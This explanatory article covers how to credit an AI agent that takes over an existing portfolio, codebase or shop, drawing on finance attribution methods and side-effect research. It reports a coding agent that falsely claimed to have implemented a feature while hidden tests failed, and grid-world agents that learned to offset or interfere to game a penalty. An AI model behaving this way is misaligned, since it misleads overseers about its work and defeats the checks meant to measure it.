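# Attributing outcomes to an AI agent that takes over an ongoing portfolio or project

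## What does it mean to credit an agent with an outcome it partly inherited?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by reading information, acting and checking the results. Evaluators mostly test agents on jobs that the agents start themselves, but a lot of real work is inherited. A fund already holds shares when a new manager arrives, and a codebase (the files that make up a piece of software) may already contain somebody's half-finished feature. The outcome an evaluator measures then includes things that were there before the agent took over. Attribution means working out how much of that outcome to credit to the agent.

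The handover, or "handoff" in papers on coding agents, is the moment when responsibility passes to a new manager. The predecessor is the person or agent in charge before the handover, and the successor is the one in charge after it. The inherited position is everything the successor receives, including holdings, code, stock, contracts, debts, defects and whatever records the predecessor kept.

### A fund, a codebase and a shop

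*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) proposes handing an institution's investment process to a network of AI agents. According to CFA Institute's blog, Enterprising Investor (2026), about fifty specialised agents forecast markets, build portfolios and vote on one another's work, while a further agent compares old forecasts with what markets did and rewrites the others' code and instructions. If an institution adopted this design, the agents would inherit whatever the investment committee had bought, and each later rewrite would pass the same holdings to a slightly different manager. On a smaller scale, the American broker Robinhood (2026) lets customers connect an agent to a separate account that holds only the money they deposit there. One use it suggests is having the agent look for lopsided holdings and rebalance them.

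*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) describes a software takeover as one agent inheriting a repository (a project's folder of code) in which another agent's work was interrupted. The successor has to reconstruct what the predecessor changed and what it had already tried, then decide which leftover files to trust.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic changed the underlying model during the experiment, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Andon Labs, its partner in the experiment, has since put AI agents in charge of whole stores and cafés (Fortune, 2026). Whoever takes over such a business inherits its stock, the orders already promised, and its customers, along with the habits those customers have picked up. Claudius's customers, for example, had learned that they could talk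 it into selling at a loss.

### How people score a fund and a coding agent

A portfolio's return is its gain or loss over a period, as a percentage of its starting value. A benchmark is a portfolio, often a market index, used for comparison, and active return is the portfolio's return minus the benchmark's. A fund that earns 9% while its benchmark earns 7% has an active return of 2 percentage points. AI researchers use "benchmark" differently, to mean a fixed set of tasks on which they score agents.

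Coding agents usually face hidden tests, which are checks that the agent never sees and that decide whether it succeeded. A run is one complete attempt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, write this down in a form that turns out to be useful well beyond code. An agent $A$ gets a request $q$ and a starting state $S$, and it works until it declares the task done or uses up its budget. Call the state it leaves behind $F_A(q,S)$. A verifier $V$ then applies the hidden tests, and the outcome of the run is

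$$y_A(S) = V(q, F_A(q,S)),$$

which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The starting state sits inside the formula next to the agent. Most coding benchmarks let readers forget this, because they use a clean start, a state with no earlier attempt at the task in it, and every agent gets the same one. After a handover, $S$ is somebody's work.

### A portfolio that goes from 100 to 105

Suppose a portfolio is worth 100 at the handover, with 60 in share A and 40 in share B. The successor, an AI agent, immediately sells half of the holding in A and puts the money into share C, with no trading costs. It makes no other trades that year. A gains 20%, B loses 10% and C gains 10%.

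| Share | At the handover | After the swap | Return over the year | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | +20% | 36 |
| B | 40 | 40 | −10% | 36 |
| C | 0 | 30 | +10% | 33 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | +5% | 105 |

How well did the agent do? There are three obvious ways to answer, and none of them works.

The final level, 105, overstates what the agent contributed, because 100 of that was there on the first day. Few people would make this mistake with a portfolio, where the statement shows the opening value. It is easier to make with code, because a test score looks like a mark for the agent. In the repositories that Li, Liu and colleagues built for handovers, the median inherited codebase already passes 98.4% of the hidden tests, so an evaluator who graded by the share of tests passed would give nearly full marks to a successor that did nothing. They avoid this problem by counting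 only complete success. In one of their runs, the agent did almost nothing. It inspected the inherited changes, ran the project's own tests, which all passed, and submitted without altering a file. It reported, "I have implemented the requested encryption package," although eleven hidden tests still failed.

The final level can also understate what an agent contributed. A manager who takes over a shop full of unsellable stock may do everything right and still show a poor balance at the end of the year.

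The natural repair is to subtract the opening value and credit the agent with the change since the handover, here a gain of 5. This removes what was already there, but it leaves in what would have happened anyway. Had nobody touched the portfolio, A would have grown from 60 to 72 and B would have shrunk from 40 to 36, for a total of 108. The agent's one trade moved 30 out of a share that gained 20% and into a share that gained 10%, and so it cost 3. Against an untouched portfolio, then, the gain of 5 doesn't even have the right sign. (An untouched portfolio is only one possible comparison, and a different one could give the agent a different mark.)

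Breaking the gain down by holding shows where the money came from, but not whose decisions made the difference. CFA Institute's *Exposure Draft Guide for Best Practices in Return Attribution Reporting* (2025) calls this breakdown "return contribution", meaning how much each holding added to the total return, with no benchmark involved. In the example, A added 6, B took away 4 and C added 3, for a total of 5. But the predecessor had picked the shares that earned the 6, and the 3 from C isn't a success for the agent, because the same money would have earned 6 if left in A.

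The remaining comparison is with the predecessor's last period. Suppose, for this paragraph only, that A had lost 10% and B had gained 20% in the year before the handover. A portfolio split 60 to 40 between them would have earned 2% that year. The successor's 5% is 3 points higher, but the whole improvement came from the change in A's and B's returns, and the successor's own trade made it smaller.

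Real handovers are messier because usually more than prices change. Project Vend went so badly in its first phase that Anthropic wrote it "would not hire Claudius". In the second phase, with newer models, profits improved and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. The improvement can't simply be credited to the newer models, because Anthropic also rewrote the agent's instructions and gave it a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also added a second agent to make merchandise, and the business expanded to New York and London. Meanwhile, the staff who were its customers had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

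The figures alone don't show how much each of these changes contributed. Anthropic also installed a "CEO" agent to impose discipline, and discounts then fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled over the same period. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of the CEO. It counted forcing Claudius to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them, among the changes that helped most. It also warned that there was no completely clean line between the two phases, which makes a before-and-after comparison less sharp. Such a comparison is also between two whole setups, of which the model is one part.

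### What goes into a result

CFA Institute's *Performance Measurement and Attribution* describes the aim of this kind of analysis as finding out whether a manager's performance is due to luck, skill or style drift, which is a manager's wandering away from the kind of investing the client hired them for. For a successor it helps to cut things a little differently, into four ingredients:

- The inherited position. In the example this is 60 in A and 40 in B.
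- Outside events, meaning whatever would have hit any manager of that position. A rose and B fell regardless of who was in charge. For a shop it might be a supplier raising prices.
- Luck, the part that could easily have come out differently with the same manager, the same position and decisions just as good. A shop gets one huge order. A coding agent's output is partly random, so two runs from the same repository can end differently.
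- The successor's decisions. Here there was one trade, plus a year of leaving things alone.

The border between luck and outside events is blurry, perhaps especially for a portfolio. A's 10-point lead over C is an outside event. Its timing, in the year after the agent swapped one for the other, might be bad luck, or it might be what the agent's way of picking shares tends to produce. A loss of 3 on a single swap is too little data to settle which. *Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, CFA Institute's training material for analysts, treats this question as a separate stage of the work. Measurement gives the overall result, attribution explains how it came about, and appraisal tries to infer the quality of the process behind it, including whether the manager was skilled or lucky. The text also cautions that appraisal often rests on limited and error-prone return data.

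The four ingredients are not amounts that add up to the result, because each changes the effect of the others. If the agent had made the same decision but A had stayed flat over the year instead of gaining 20%, the untouched portfolio would have ended at 96 and the agent's at 99. The swap would then have earned 3 instead of costing 3. If the year's returns had been unchanged but the predecessor had left 40 in A and 60 in B instead of the reverse, swapping half of A for C would have cost 2 instead of 3, even though the agent followed the same rule.

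The last ingredient raises a further difficulty. The agent kept all 40 of B, and B lost 4. That loss could be attributed to the predecessor, because it bought B, or to the successor, because it had a year in which to sell B. The table doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on what one thinks a successor should do with an inherited position by default, and choosing that default is already choosing what to compare the agent with.

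### Who is asking

People want an answer for different reasons, and one number won't necessarily serve them all.

A fund's owner can use the figure of 105 to know how rich they are, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether to keep the agent. An article on Enterprising Investor makes roughly this distinction, with total return mattering more to asset owners and the drivers of active return mattering when somebody has to choose a manager. The owner's decisions also need to be separated from the manager's. CFA Institute uses "macro attribution" for analysis of the fund sponsor's decisions and "micro attribution" for analysis of the individual portfolio manager's. If the owner had ordered the agent to halve its stake in A, the sale would be attributed to the owner and only the choice of C to the agent. Investment firms already explain results to clients in reports of this general kind, and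 CFA Institute's *Guide for Return Attribution Reporting* (2026), published in November, is meant to make those explanations clearer and more consistent.

The designer of an AI benchmark wants a score that reflects the agent rather than the luck of what it inherited, and can get one by giving every agent the same inheritance. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, do this with 1,039 tasks and six models, all of which receive the same history and take over at the same point. They argue that a final outcome alone doesn't establish whether a successor continued well, so they also check how it treated what was already settled. For example, if the predecessor has updated a customer's address, the successor shouldn't do it again. The scores are averages over many inherited positions, which is right for a benchmark but may not be much help to an owner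 with one unusual portfolio.

Developers comparing models want to know what changes when only the model changes, so for them the new tools and instructions in Project Vend confound the comparison. The shop's owner might not care, since the owner gets the model, tools and instructions together. Developers also need to specify which task they mean. In tests by Li, Maeda and colleagues, when models had structured notes from the predecessor's work, Claude Sonnet 5 did best at finding the relevant code, while GPT-5.4 did best at carrying unfinished work forward.

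According to Enterprising Investor, European regulators want investment decisions that involve AI to be explainable and attributable to a responsible party. Attribution in this sense means identifying who is accountable for a decision, and a manager can be fully accountable for a trade that made no difference to the result.

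## Compared with what should the agent's work be judged?

An agent's contribution is the gap between how things turned out and how they would have turned out under some other way of running the same inherited position. Call the inherited position $s$ and the outcome of running it $Y$. Then

$$\text{contribution} = Y(\text{successor}, s) - \mathbb{E}\big[Y(\text{reference}, s)\big].$$

The reference policy is that other way of running things. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for its average result, since nobody ran it and it could have gone several ways. Both terms start from the same $s$, so any inherited value that both policies would have kept cancels out. If both also face the same prices and accidents, much of the effect of outside events cancels too. The agent's luck does not cancel, so to separate it from the agent's performance, an evaluator would need to average the first term as well, which takes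 repeated runs.

In the portfolio example the reference is easy to compute, because 100 is too little money to move a share price. A, B and C would have earned the same returns whoever owned them, so the result of any fixed rule can be calculated from those returns. This doesn't work for a shop, because customers react to whoever is running it.

The formula does not specify the reference. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026), which divides credit among a learning agent's actions, lists three options for a similar reference: random behaviour, some fixed policy, or the agent's own usual behaviour. Comparison with usual behaviour can show whether a particular action mattered, but it is little use to an owner because an agent compared with its own usual behaviour scores about zero on average, however good it is.

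Measuring against the best possible result doesn't help much either. A manager with perfect foresight would have put all 100 into A and finished at 120, and almost any real manager would look bad by comparison. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy object to this standard in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) because a result below the best can still be beneficial.

### Five reference policies

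| Reference policy | Value at the end | Contribution of the agent, which ended at 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a market index | 104 | +1 |
| Leave everything untouched | 108 | −3 |
| Keep the predecessor, who planned to move all of B into C | 116 | −11 |
| Give the position to other successors | 103 on average | +2 |
| Start afresh | depends on what the agent would have bought | unknown |

Comparing the agent with an index suits an owner who wonders whether to pay for a manager at all, and it needs only published returns. But an index starts with no inherited holdings, so to fit the formula, the policy has to be "sell everything on the first day and buy the index", including any fees and taxes. The comparison also credits the agent with the predecessor's good picks. The untouched shares would have beaten the index by 4, and the agent's trade lost 3 of that, so the agent gets +1 even though its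 trade reduced the return. Outside finance, in a software project for example, there is often nothing like an index to use.

Comparing the agent's results with those of a portfolio left untouched shows the owner whether the agent's changes helped. The evaluator needs a list of the holdings at the handover and their later prices. Finance has a family of holdings-based measures built on this idea. In the example, the comparison isolates the effect of the one swap exactly. It doesn't penalize inaction, so it leaves out the 4 lost on B.

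An owner who wants to know whether the handover was a good idea needs to compare the agent's result with what the predecessor would have achieved by staying on. Suppose the predecessor had planned to move all of B into C immediately. The 60 in A would have grown to 72 and the 40 moved into C to 44, for a total of 116. The agent fell 11 short of that, 3 from selling half of A and 8 from holding B. This comparison therefore attributes the loss on B to the agent, whereas a comparison with the untouched portfolio attributes it to nobody.

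This comparison needs a plan that somebody wrote down before the results came in, because a departed manager who knows the results tends to remember their intentions as better than they were. Even a written plan might have changed during the year. The comparison may be easier when the predecessor is an AI, since an evaluator can sometimes keep it running on a copy of the portfolio or project. If the owner replaced the predecessor after unusually bad results, those results are a poor guide to how it would have performed afterwards.

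Someone choosing between agents would naturally compare each one with other successors. The evaluator gives each agent a copy of the same position and keeps everything else the same. *Handoff Debt* uses the same kind of control but varies only the handover record, keeping the predecessor, the repository and the successor fixed. This method is practical for a repository, which is easy to copy, but impossible for a real shop. The result also depends on which agents are in the comparison group. Our agent beats the other agents' average of 103, but the untouched portfolio does better than both, so on this evidence the agent did less damage than its rivals did on average. The 103 is also uncertain because it comes from only a few runs.

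A fresh start is the comparison for deciding whether the inheritance was worth keeping. For the portfolio it means selling everything and investing 100 in cash as if for a new client. For code it means discarding the predecessor's changes and working from the original request. Li, Liu and colleagues test agents on the same tasks from a clean start and from inherited work, but their comparison changes $s$, so it measures how the inheritance affects the agent rather than what the agent contributes from a given $s$. To fit the formula, a fresh start has to begin at $s$ and count the money or effort needed to clear it away.

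Sometimes the predecessor's work can't be cleared away. *Do Not Restart* (2026), which deals with models that use software tools to take over partly finished work, separates "fixed progress" that the successor must preserve from "open work" that remains. For example, if the predecessor has already sent a customer a refund, the successor can't start from the state before the refund.

### Why the sign changes

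The agent's result is 105 in every comparison, while the reference ranges from 103 to 116, so the agent's contribution is positive if the reference is below 105 and negative if it is above. The different contributions are consistent with one another. For example, +1 and −3 differ by 4 because the index and the untouched portfolio ended 4 apart, a gap the agent did not cause.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, found a similar dependence when they measured how much each agent in a team matters. They tried removing an agent, changing its underlying model and improving its instructions. On PlanCraft, a planning test based on Minecraft, removal concentrated the measured importance in a few roles when one agent, the orchestrator, coordinated the others. Changing the model spread it much more evenly. They concluded that an attribution score depends on the question being asked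 and isn't a fixed property of the agent.

Anyone who sees the results first can pick a reference that gives the sign they want. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risk of agents' actions, avoids a similar problem by writing the safe default action into the contract in advance, so the operator can't choose it after seeing the price. The same rule would work for a handover. A reasonable test for which reference to write down is whether the person asking could really have chosen it. For example, an owner who would never have bought an index fund learns little from the +1.

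Asking a language model to predict how the reference would have gone would save effort, but the prediction may be too optimistic. In a similar test, Lu and colleagues had models predict how a team would do without one of its members. The predictions disagreed with real runs in 30–52% of PlanCraft cases, mostly by predicting success where the team failed. If the same bias appeared after a handover, it would make the successor look worse than it was.

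### The same choice in research on side effects

AI safety researchers faced this problem when trying to stop agents from doing needless damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes reducing an agent's reward according to how far the world has moved from a baseline state. The paper compares three baselines in small grid worlds and shows that each could go wrong.

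The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent took over. Crediting a fund manager with the change since the handover uses this baseline. It was also tested in a grid world where an agent is penalized for changes from the starting state. In this world, a dish of sushi travels along a restaurant's conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent is penalized even though the customer ate it. With two of the three distance measures tested, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt, a behavior called interference.

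The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since it arrived, much like the untouched portfolio. It avoids the sushi problem, since the customer eats in that world too. But it creates a different problem when there is a vase on the belt and the agent is rewarded for rescuing it before it falls off and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several of the penalties, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behaviour called offsetting.

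Stepwise inaction compares the world with what it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action then incurs its penalty once, and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore projected both worlds forward to catch such effects.

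Their projection can still leave the agent with no incentive to prevent harm it has set in motion. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, described an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which will let the wind knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the open door is the default, so closing it earns nothing. They recommended running the baseline from the beginning instead. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found neither solution satisfactory. People want the agent to offset its effects by closing the door but not by putting the vase back, and the available baselines encouraged both or neither.

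These incentives don't transfer directly to a takeover, because a side-effects penalty pulls an agent towards the baseline, while an owner wants the successor to beat it. But the point where the baseline branches off matters in both cases. Suppose a successor takes over a shop in January, cancels its insurance in March, and the shop burns down in June. If the evaluator uses the January position as the baseline, the uninsured loss is attributed to the successor. If the evaluator resets the baseline every month, the June comparison starts with a shop that is already uninsured, so the loss isn't counted against the successor unless the evaluator counted the risk in March.

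### When nobody can leave the position alone

An untouched portfolio is a reasonable baseline because shares can sit in an account. Lindner and colleagues give the case of an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver, where doing nothing would probably lead to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that on a winding road the default is always a crash, so a penalty based on inaction won't count coffee that the agent spills in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. For attribution, the problem is that almost any driver who stays on the road looks excellent compared with a crash.

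Shops and servers are more like the car than the shares. It isn't clear what leaving a shop untouched would mean. The doors might stay locked, or the staff might keep serving while nobody reorders stock. Deliveries under old contracts might continue until the money runs out. Each interpretation gives a different loss, and so a different contribution for the agent. A server might run unattended for months and then fail when its disk fills up, in which case the agent's maintenance is worth nothing or nearly everything, depending on when the evaluation ends.

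Lu and colleagues discuss a version of this for teams of agents. Removing the orchestrator can stop the system from running, and a common workaround is to score the result as zero. They point out that this may confuse an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

One fix is to replace "do nothing" with minimal upkeep, such as paying the bills, reordering what has sold and installing security updates. But two evaluators could define minimal upkeep quite differently. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggested "following the road", but admitted that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues considered having experts design a safe default, but thought this would be slow and not always feasible.

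The other fix is to compare the agent's work with what would really happen without it. Marklund and colleagues define "baseline value" as the value if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on from the present state. For a handover, that usually means the predecessor stays. This can be a much more demanding standard than assuming that nothing changes. In their toy grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state as it already is and 3.7 from the improvements people would go on to make. An agent that achieved 6 there would do better than if nothing had changed, but worse than the people it replaced.

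### Value that comes from the combination

A contribution holds the inherited position fixed and varies who runs it. Sometimes an owner wants to divide the credit between the two, perhaps because the predecessor is due a bonus. This gets difficult when the position and the successor happen to suit each other. Take a separate example, a shop's yearly profit:

| | Ordinary manager | The agent |
|---|---|---|
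| Ordinary position | 50 | 70 |
| Inherited position | 60 | 95 |

The agent is worth 20 in the top row and 35 in the bottom row. The inherited position is worth 10 under an ordinary manager and 25 under the agent. Separately, the agent and the position would add 30 to the ordinary 50, but together they add 45, so the extra 15 comes from combining them. Maybe the predecessor left detailed sales records that the agent reads but an ordinary manager never would. Such combinations seem to matter in practice, since Li, Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of coding agents from a clean start can reverse when they inherit work.

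The standard way to divide such a surplus is the Shapley value, which gives each contributor the average amount it adds to the total when contributors join one at a time, taken over every possible order. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics traces the method to a 1953 paper by L. S. Shapley. Here the agent adds 20 if it joins first and 35 if it joins second, so its share is 27.5. The position adds 10 or 25, so its share is 17.5, and the two shares add up to the full 45.

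This is the only rule that satisfies four assumptions: the shares add up to the whole, a contributor that never changes the result gets nothing, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and each contributor's share of two combined results equals the sum of its shares of the separate results. An evaluator has several reasons to hesitate over these assumptions, even though they sound harmless.

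One is that a handover has only one possible order. Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018) raised this about algorithms in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, arguing that the ordinary Shapley value is unfair to older algorithms that later work overtook. Their "temporal" version averages only over orders that match the real dates. For the shop, it gives the position 10 and the agent 35, which is also the agent's contribution with an ordinary manager as the reference. This is the reverse of the effect Kotthoff and colleagues wanted. Using the real order protects the older algorithm when both solve the same problems, but when the two complement each other, as here, the later one gets the whole 15. A predecessor could fairly reply that the records were worth 25 to this successor.

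Another reason is that the average includes situations the owner never faced. The agent's 20 comes from running an ordinary shop, which this owner doesn't have. *Who's responsible?* (Yona, Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) adapts the Shapley value to divide credit between a learning algorithm and its training data. It averages the algorithm's lead over a standard one across random subsets of the data. On three disease-prediction tasks, one algorithm received a positive value although it did worse than the standard one on the full data. Such an average may help someone choosing an algorithm for many datasets of different sizes, but the owner of one shop probably needs to know what difference the agent made in that shop.

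Yona and colleagues also warn against treating the standard algorithm as an equal party when dividing credit, because a developer who merely submitted a copy of it would then receive credit. The table avoids this by using the ordinary manager only as a starting point, so a successor identical to that manager would add nothing in either row.

The rule can also encourage bad decisions. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove that when a creator can reach the same kind of result by several routes, the Shapley assumptions don't allow credit to depend on the routes not taken. In their key example, one route is entirely the creator's own work but worth very little, while another is worth far more but relies entirely on somebody else's work. The creator gets credit only on the first route, and so has a reason to take it. Likewise, a successor might rewrite good inherited code just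 to get credit. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that dropping the assumption about combined results allows rules without this incentive. One such rule splits the value equally among everybody who could have affected it, regardless of who contributed more.

An evaluator can also decline to split the surplus. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, describes a layout that shows the separate and joint effects of two risk factors, using the contraceptive pill and a clotting mutation as the example. For the shop, the evaluator would publish 50, 60, 70 and 95 and leave the 15 unassigned. The 15 itself depends on the convention that separate effects add, which makes the expected joint result 80. If they multiply instead (20% better for the position, 40% for the agent), the expected result is 84 and the surplus falls to 11. Any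 of these calculations needs all four numbers, and a real handover produces only the 95.

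## How does finance divide up a return, and what does it do with inherited holdings?

For half a century, investment firms have divided returns among the decisions that produced them. Their usual method compares a portfolio with a benchmark and treats every difference as the manager's choice. This is often wrong after a handover, because the new manager inherited many of the differences.

### From Fama to Brinson

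Bacon (2019), in *Performance Attribution*, dates the subject from a 1972 paper by the economist Eugene Fama. Fama took a portfolio's return $r$, subtracted the rate $r_F$ on a riskless investment, and split the rest in two:

$$r - r_F = \underbrace{\beta(b - r_F)}_{\text{market risk}} + \underbrace{r - r_F - \beta(b - r_F)}_{\text{selectivity}}$$

Here $b$ is the market's return and $\beta$ measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. Anyone could have earned the market-risk part by taking the same amount of market risk. Selectivity is the return added by the choice of securities.

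In the same year, a working group of British investment analysts published a method that needed no estimate of risk. It compared a pension fund's return with what two imaginary funds would have earned. The first held the client's policy mix of asset classes and earned index returns in each. The second held the manager's actual mix, also at index returns. The manager's mix accounted for the difference between the two imaginary funds' returns, and picking securities accounted for whatever the real fund earned beyond the second.

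The method is named after Gary Brinson. Brinson and Nimrod Fachler published formulas for it in 1985, and a year later Brinson, Randolph Hood and Gilbert Beebower set out the general framework. They also applied it to a sample of pension funds and concluded that long-term policy explained most of the difference in returns between them. Bacon calls this use of the method controversial. The formulas seem to be older than the 1985 paper, as Bacon traces them to the record of an actuaries' discussion in October 1974.

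For each sector $i$, let $w_i$ be its weight in the portfolio and $W_i$ its weight in the index. Let $r_i$ be the return on the portfolio's holdings in that sector, $b_i$ the index's return there, and $b$ the return of the whole index. Then

$$\text{allocation}_i = (w_i - W_i)(b_i - b)$$

$$\text{selection}_i = W_i(r_i - b_i)$$

$$\text{interaction}_i = (w_i - W_i)(r_i - b_i)$$

Allocation is positive when the portfolio holds more than the index does of a sector that beat the index overall, or less of one that lagged. Selection is the difference between the portfolio's return in a sector and the index's return in that sector, multiplied by the index's weight there. Interaction is the difference in weight multiplied by the difference in return, so it is zero unless the portfolio differs from the index in both. The three effects, summed over all sectors, equal the active return.

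People often associate a slightly different allocation formula, $(w_i - W_i)b_i$, with the 1986 paper. It gives the same total but a different figure for each sector. If the index gained 4%, a manager who put extra money into a sector that gained 2% would get credit under this formula and a penalty under the 1985 one. The 1985 version is far more common, and it makes more sense, since the extra money would have earned more in the index as a whole.

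### The agent's year in two sectors

In the portfolio example, A and C are technology shares and B is a utility. The index is half technology and half utilities. The frozen portfolio is the untouched portfolio from the earlier comparison.

| Sector | Index weight | Index return | Weight in both portfolios | Agent's return | Frozen portfolio's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 50% | +14% | 60% | +15% | +20% |
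| Utilities | 50% | −6% | 40% | −10% | −10% |
| Total | 100% | +4% | 100% | +5% | +8% |

For the agent, allocation is 0.1 × (14 − 4) in technology plus −0.1 × (−6 − 4) in utilities, or 1.0 + 1.0. Selection is 0.5 × (15 − 14) plus 0.5 × (−10 + 6), or 0.5 − 2.0. Interaction is 0.1 × 1 plus −0.1 × −4, or 0.1 + 0.4. The second row below shows the results of the same calculations for the frozen portfolio.

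| | Allocation | Selection | Interaction | Active return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | +2.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Frozen portfolio | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +4 |
| Difference | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −3 |

The agent inherited a portfolio with 60% in technology, and its one trade swapped one technology share for another, so it never chose a sector. An evaluator who saw only the first row would still conclude that the agent is good at choosing sectors and bad at choosing shares.

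The selection score is no better as a guide. The agent scores −2.0 on B, which its predecessor bought, and +0.5 in technology, the only sector where the agent traded. The technology score is positive despite the agent's one bad trade because the half of A that it kept pulled its technology return above the sector's.

Subtracting the frozen portfolio's row removes all of this. The allocation effects cancel, as they should for an agent that left the sector weights alone, and so does everything to do with utilities. What remains is the loss of 3, all of it from technology shares. For a single trade, that is a laborious way of finding a number that the untouched portfolio already gave. For a successor that made four hundred trades, it would show which kind of decision did the damage. (One could also drop the index and use the inherited portfolio as the benchmark from the start, which has problems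 of its own.)

### Who owns the interaction term?

The −0.5 in the last row is the predecessor's 10 extra points of weight in technology multiplied by the 5 points that the agent's swap took off the technology return. It is awkward to attribute because neither the extra weight nor the swap produced it alone, much as neither the manager nor the position alone produced the shop's extra 15.

Analysts disagree about how to treat the interaction term even when a single manager made every decision. According to Bacon, Laker thought it could sometimes explain more than the other effects, while Spaulding advised calculating it, studying it and preferably reporting it separately. Campisi and Bacon would include it in selection, arguing that no manager makes a decision about interaction. Selection then becomes $w_i(r_i - b_i)$, which uses the portfolio's weight instead of the index's. This fits a manager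 who first divides the money among sectors and then picks shares within each one.

Whether folding interaction into selection works well depends on what the agent did. It works in the example, where the agent's selection becomes −1.0 and the frozen portfolio's +2.0, so the whole loss of 3 is correctly attributed to share picking. Suppose the agent had instead left C alone and moved 10 from A into B. The year would still have ended at 105, with the same loss of 3 against the frozen portfolio, but the loss would have been split into −2.0 in allocation, nothing in selection and −1.0 in interaction. Folding would then attribute a loss of 1.0 to share picking, although the agent had only changed how much it held of the shares it was given.

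After a handover, the right treatment of the interaction term depends on who made which decision, and the standard rule assumes an order of decisions that may not match what happened. CFA Institute's *Guide for Best Practices in Return Attribution Reporting* (2025), a draft for public comment, advised firms either to combine interaction with selection or to show it separately. It advised against ignoring interaction or splitting it evenly between allocation and selection. For an inherited portfolio, showing it separately looks safer.

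### Why two years don't add up

The formulas cover one period. Suppose the portfolio and the index both gain 10% in a second year. The portfolio goes from 105 to 115.5 and the index from 104 to 114.4, so the lead is now 1.1. The yearly leads were 1 and 0, which add up to only 1. The other 0.1 is the second year's 10% gain on the first year's lead, and neither year's attribution includes it. If a new manager had taken over at the start of the second year, that 0.1 would be growth in the old manager's lead during the new manager's tenure.

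Analysts account for the missing amount with two kinds of rules. Smoothing rules spread it over the existing effects. Carino (1999) did this with logarithms, and Menchero (2000) looked for the spread that would change each effect least. Linking rules, such as those of GRAP (1997), Frongello (2002) and Bonafede, Foresti and Matheos (2002), compound the effects from one period to the next. Reversing the order of the periods changes the results of linking rules, which Frongello considers a strength and critics such as Laker consider a weakness.

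Another solution is to measure the lead as a ratio, $(1+r)/(1+b) - 1$. This "geometric" lead is 0.96% after the first year and still 0.96% after the second, since 115.5/114.4 equals 105/104. Bacon, who published a method of this type, prefers it partly for that reason.

The choice of rule may matter less than the size of the literature suggests. In *Multi-Period Performance Attribution*, a paper from the software firm Ortec Finance, Leerink and van Breukelen give a two-period example in which the combined effects come to 2.62 points against a true lead of 2.57. They also tested three rules on daily data from 2013 for a portfolio of developed and emerging markets. The portfolio led by 2.23 points, and results under the three rules differed by no more than 0.01 in how much of that lead came from allocation or from selection. Treating the year as one period instead of many days had a larger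 effect, changing selection from about 0.81 to 0.75. The test covered only one portfolio in one fairly ordinary year, with no deposits or changes of manager.

Their other finding is more relevant to handovers. They took a portfolio that was split equally between two segments, as its benchmark was, and differed from the benchmark only in the shares it held in one segment. Those shares outperformed the benchmark's, so by the end of the first period that segment had grown to about 54.1% of the portfolio, against 53.2% of the benchmark. In the second period the formulas therefore produced an allocation effect, though nobody had made an allocation decision. No smoothing rule removes this effect, because it comes from the Brinson formulas themselves.

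The same thing happens during the agent's year. Technology rises from 60% to 65.7% of its portfolio and from 50% to 54.8% of the index, so the overweight grows from 10 points to nearly 11 without a trade. A third manager taking over at that point would inherit some weights that the predecessor chose, some that the agent chose by swapping, and some that result only from last year's price changes. Leerink and van Breukelen propose treating drift as a separate effect. This would help with the part due to prices, but it can't distinguish one manager's past decisions from another's.

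Measuring over shorter periods doesn't solve this either. Bacon reports that DiBartolomeo objected to daily attribution partly because managers don't start each trading day with a fresh set of decisions. Most of the portfolio carries over from the day before, so treating 250 days as 250 independent tests overstates the evidence and makes analysts too ready to attribute a result to skill. A new manager that keeps most of what it inherited is an extreme case, because a year of daily figures may reflect only one real decision.

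### When the benchmark is wrong

All the effects are measured against the index, so a badly chosen index can make the agent look skilled when it isn't. Suppose the fund's owner had always wanted 60% in technology and 40% in utilities. The proper benchmark would be the two sector indices at those weights, which gained 6%. The agent's 5% return is then 1 point behind the benchmark instead of 1 point ahead. Its allocation effect falls from +2.0 points to zero, because the earlier figure arose only from the difference between the index's weights and the ones the owner had asked for.

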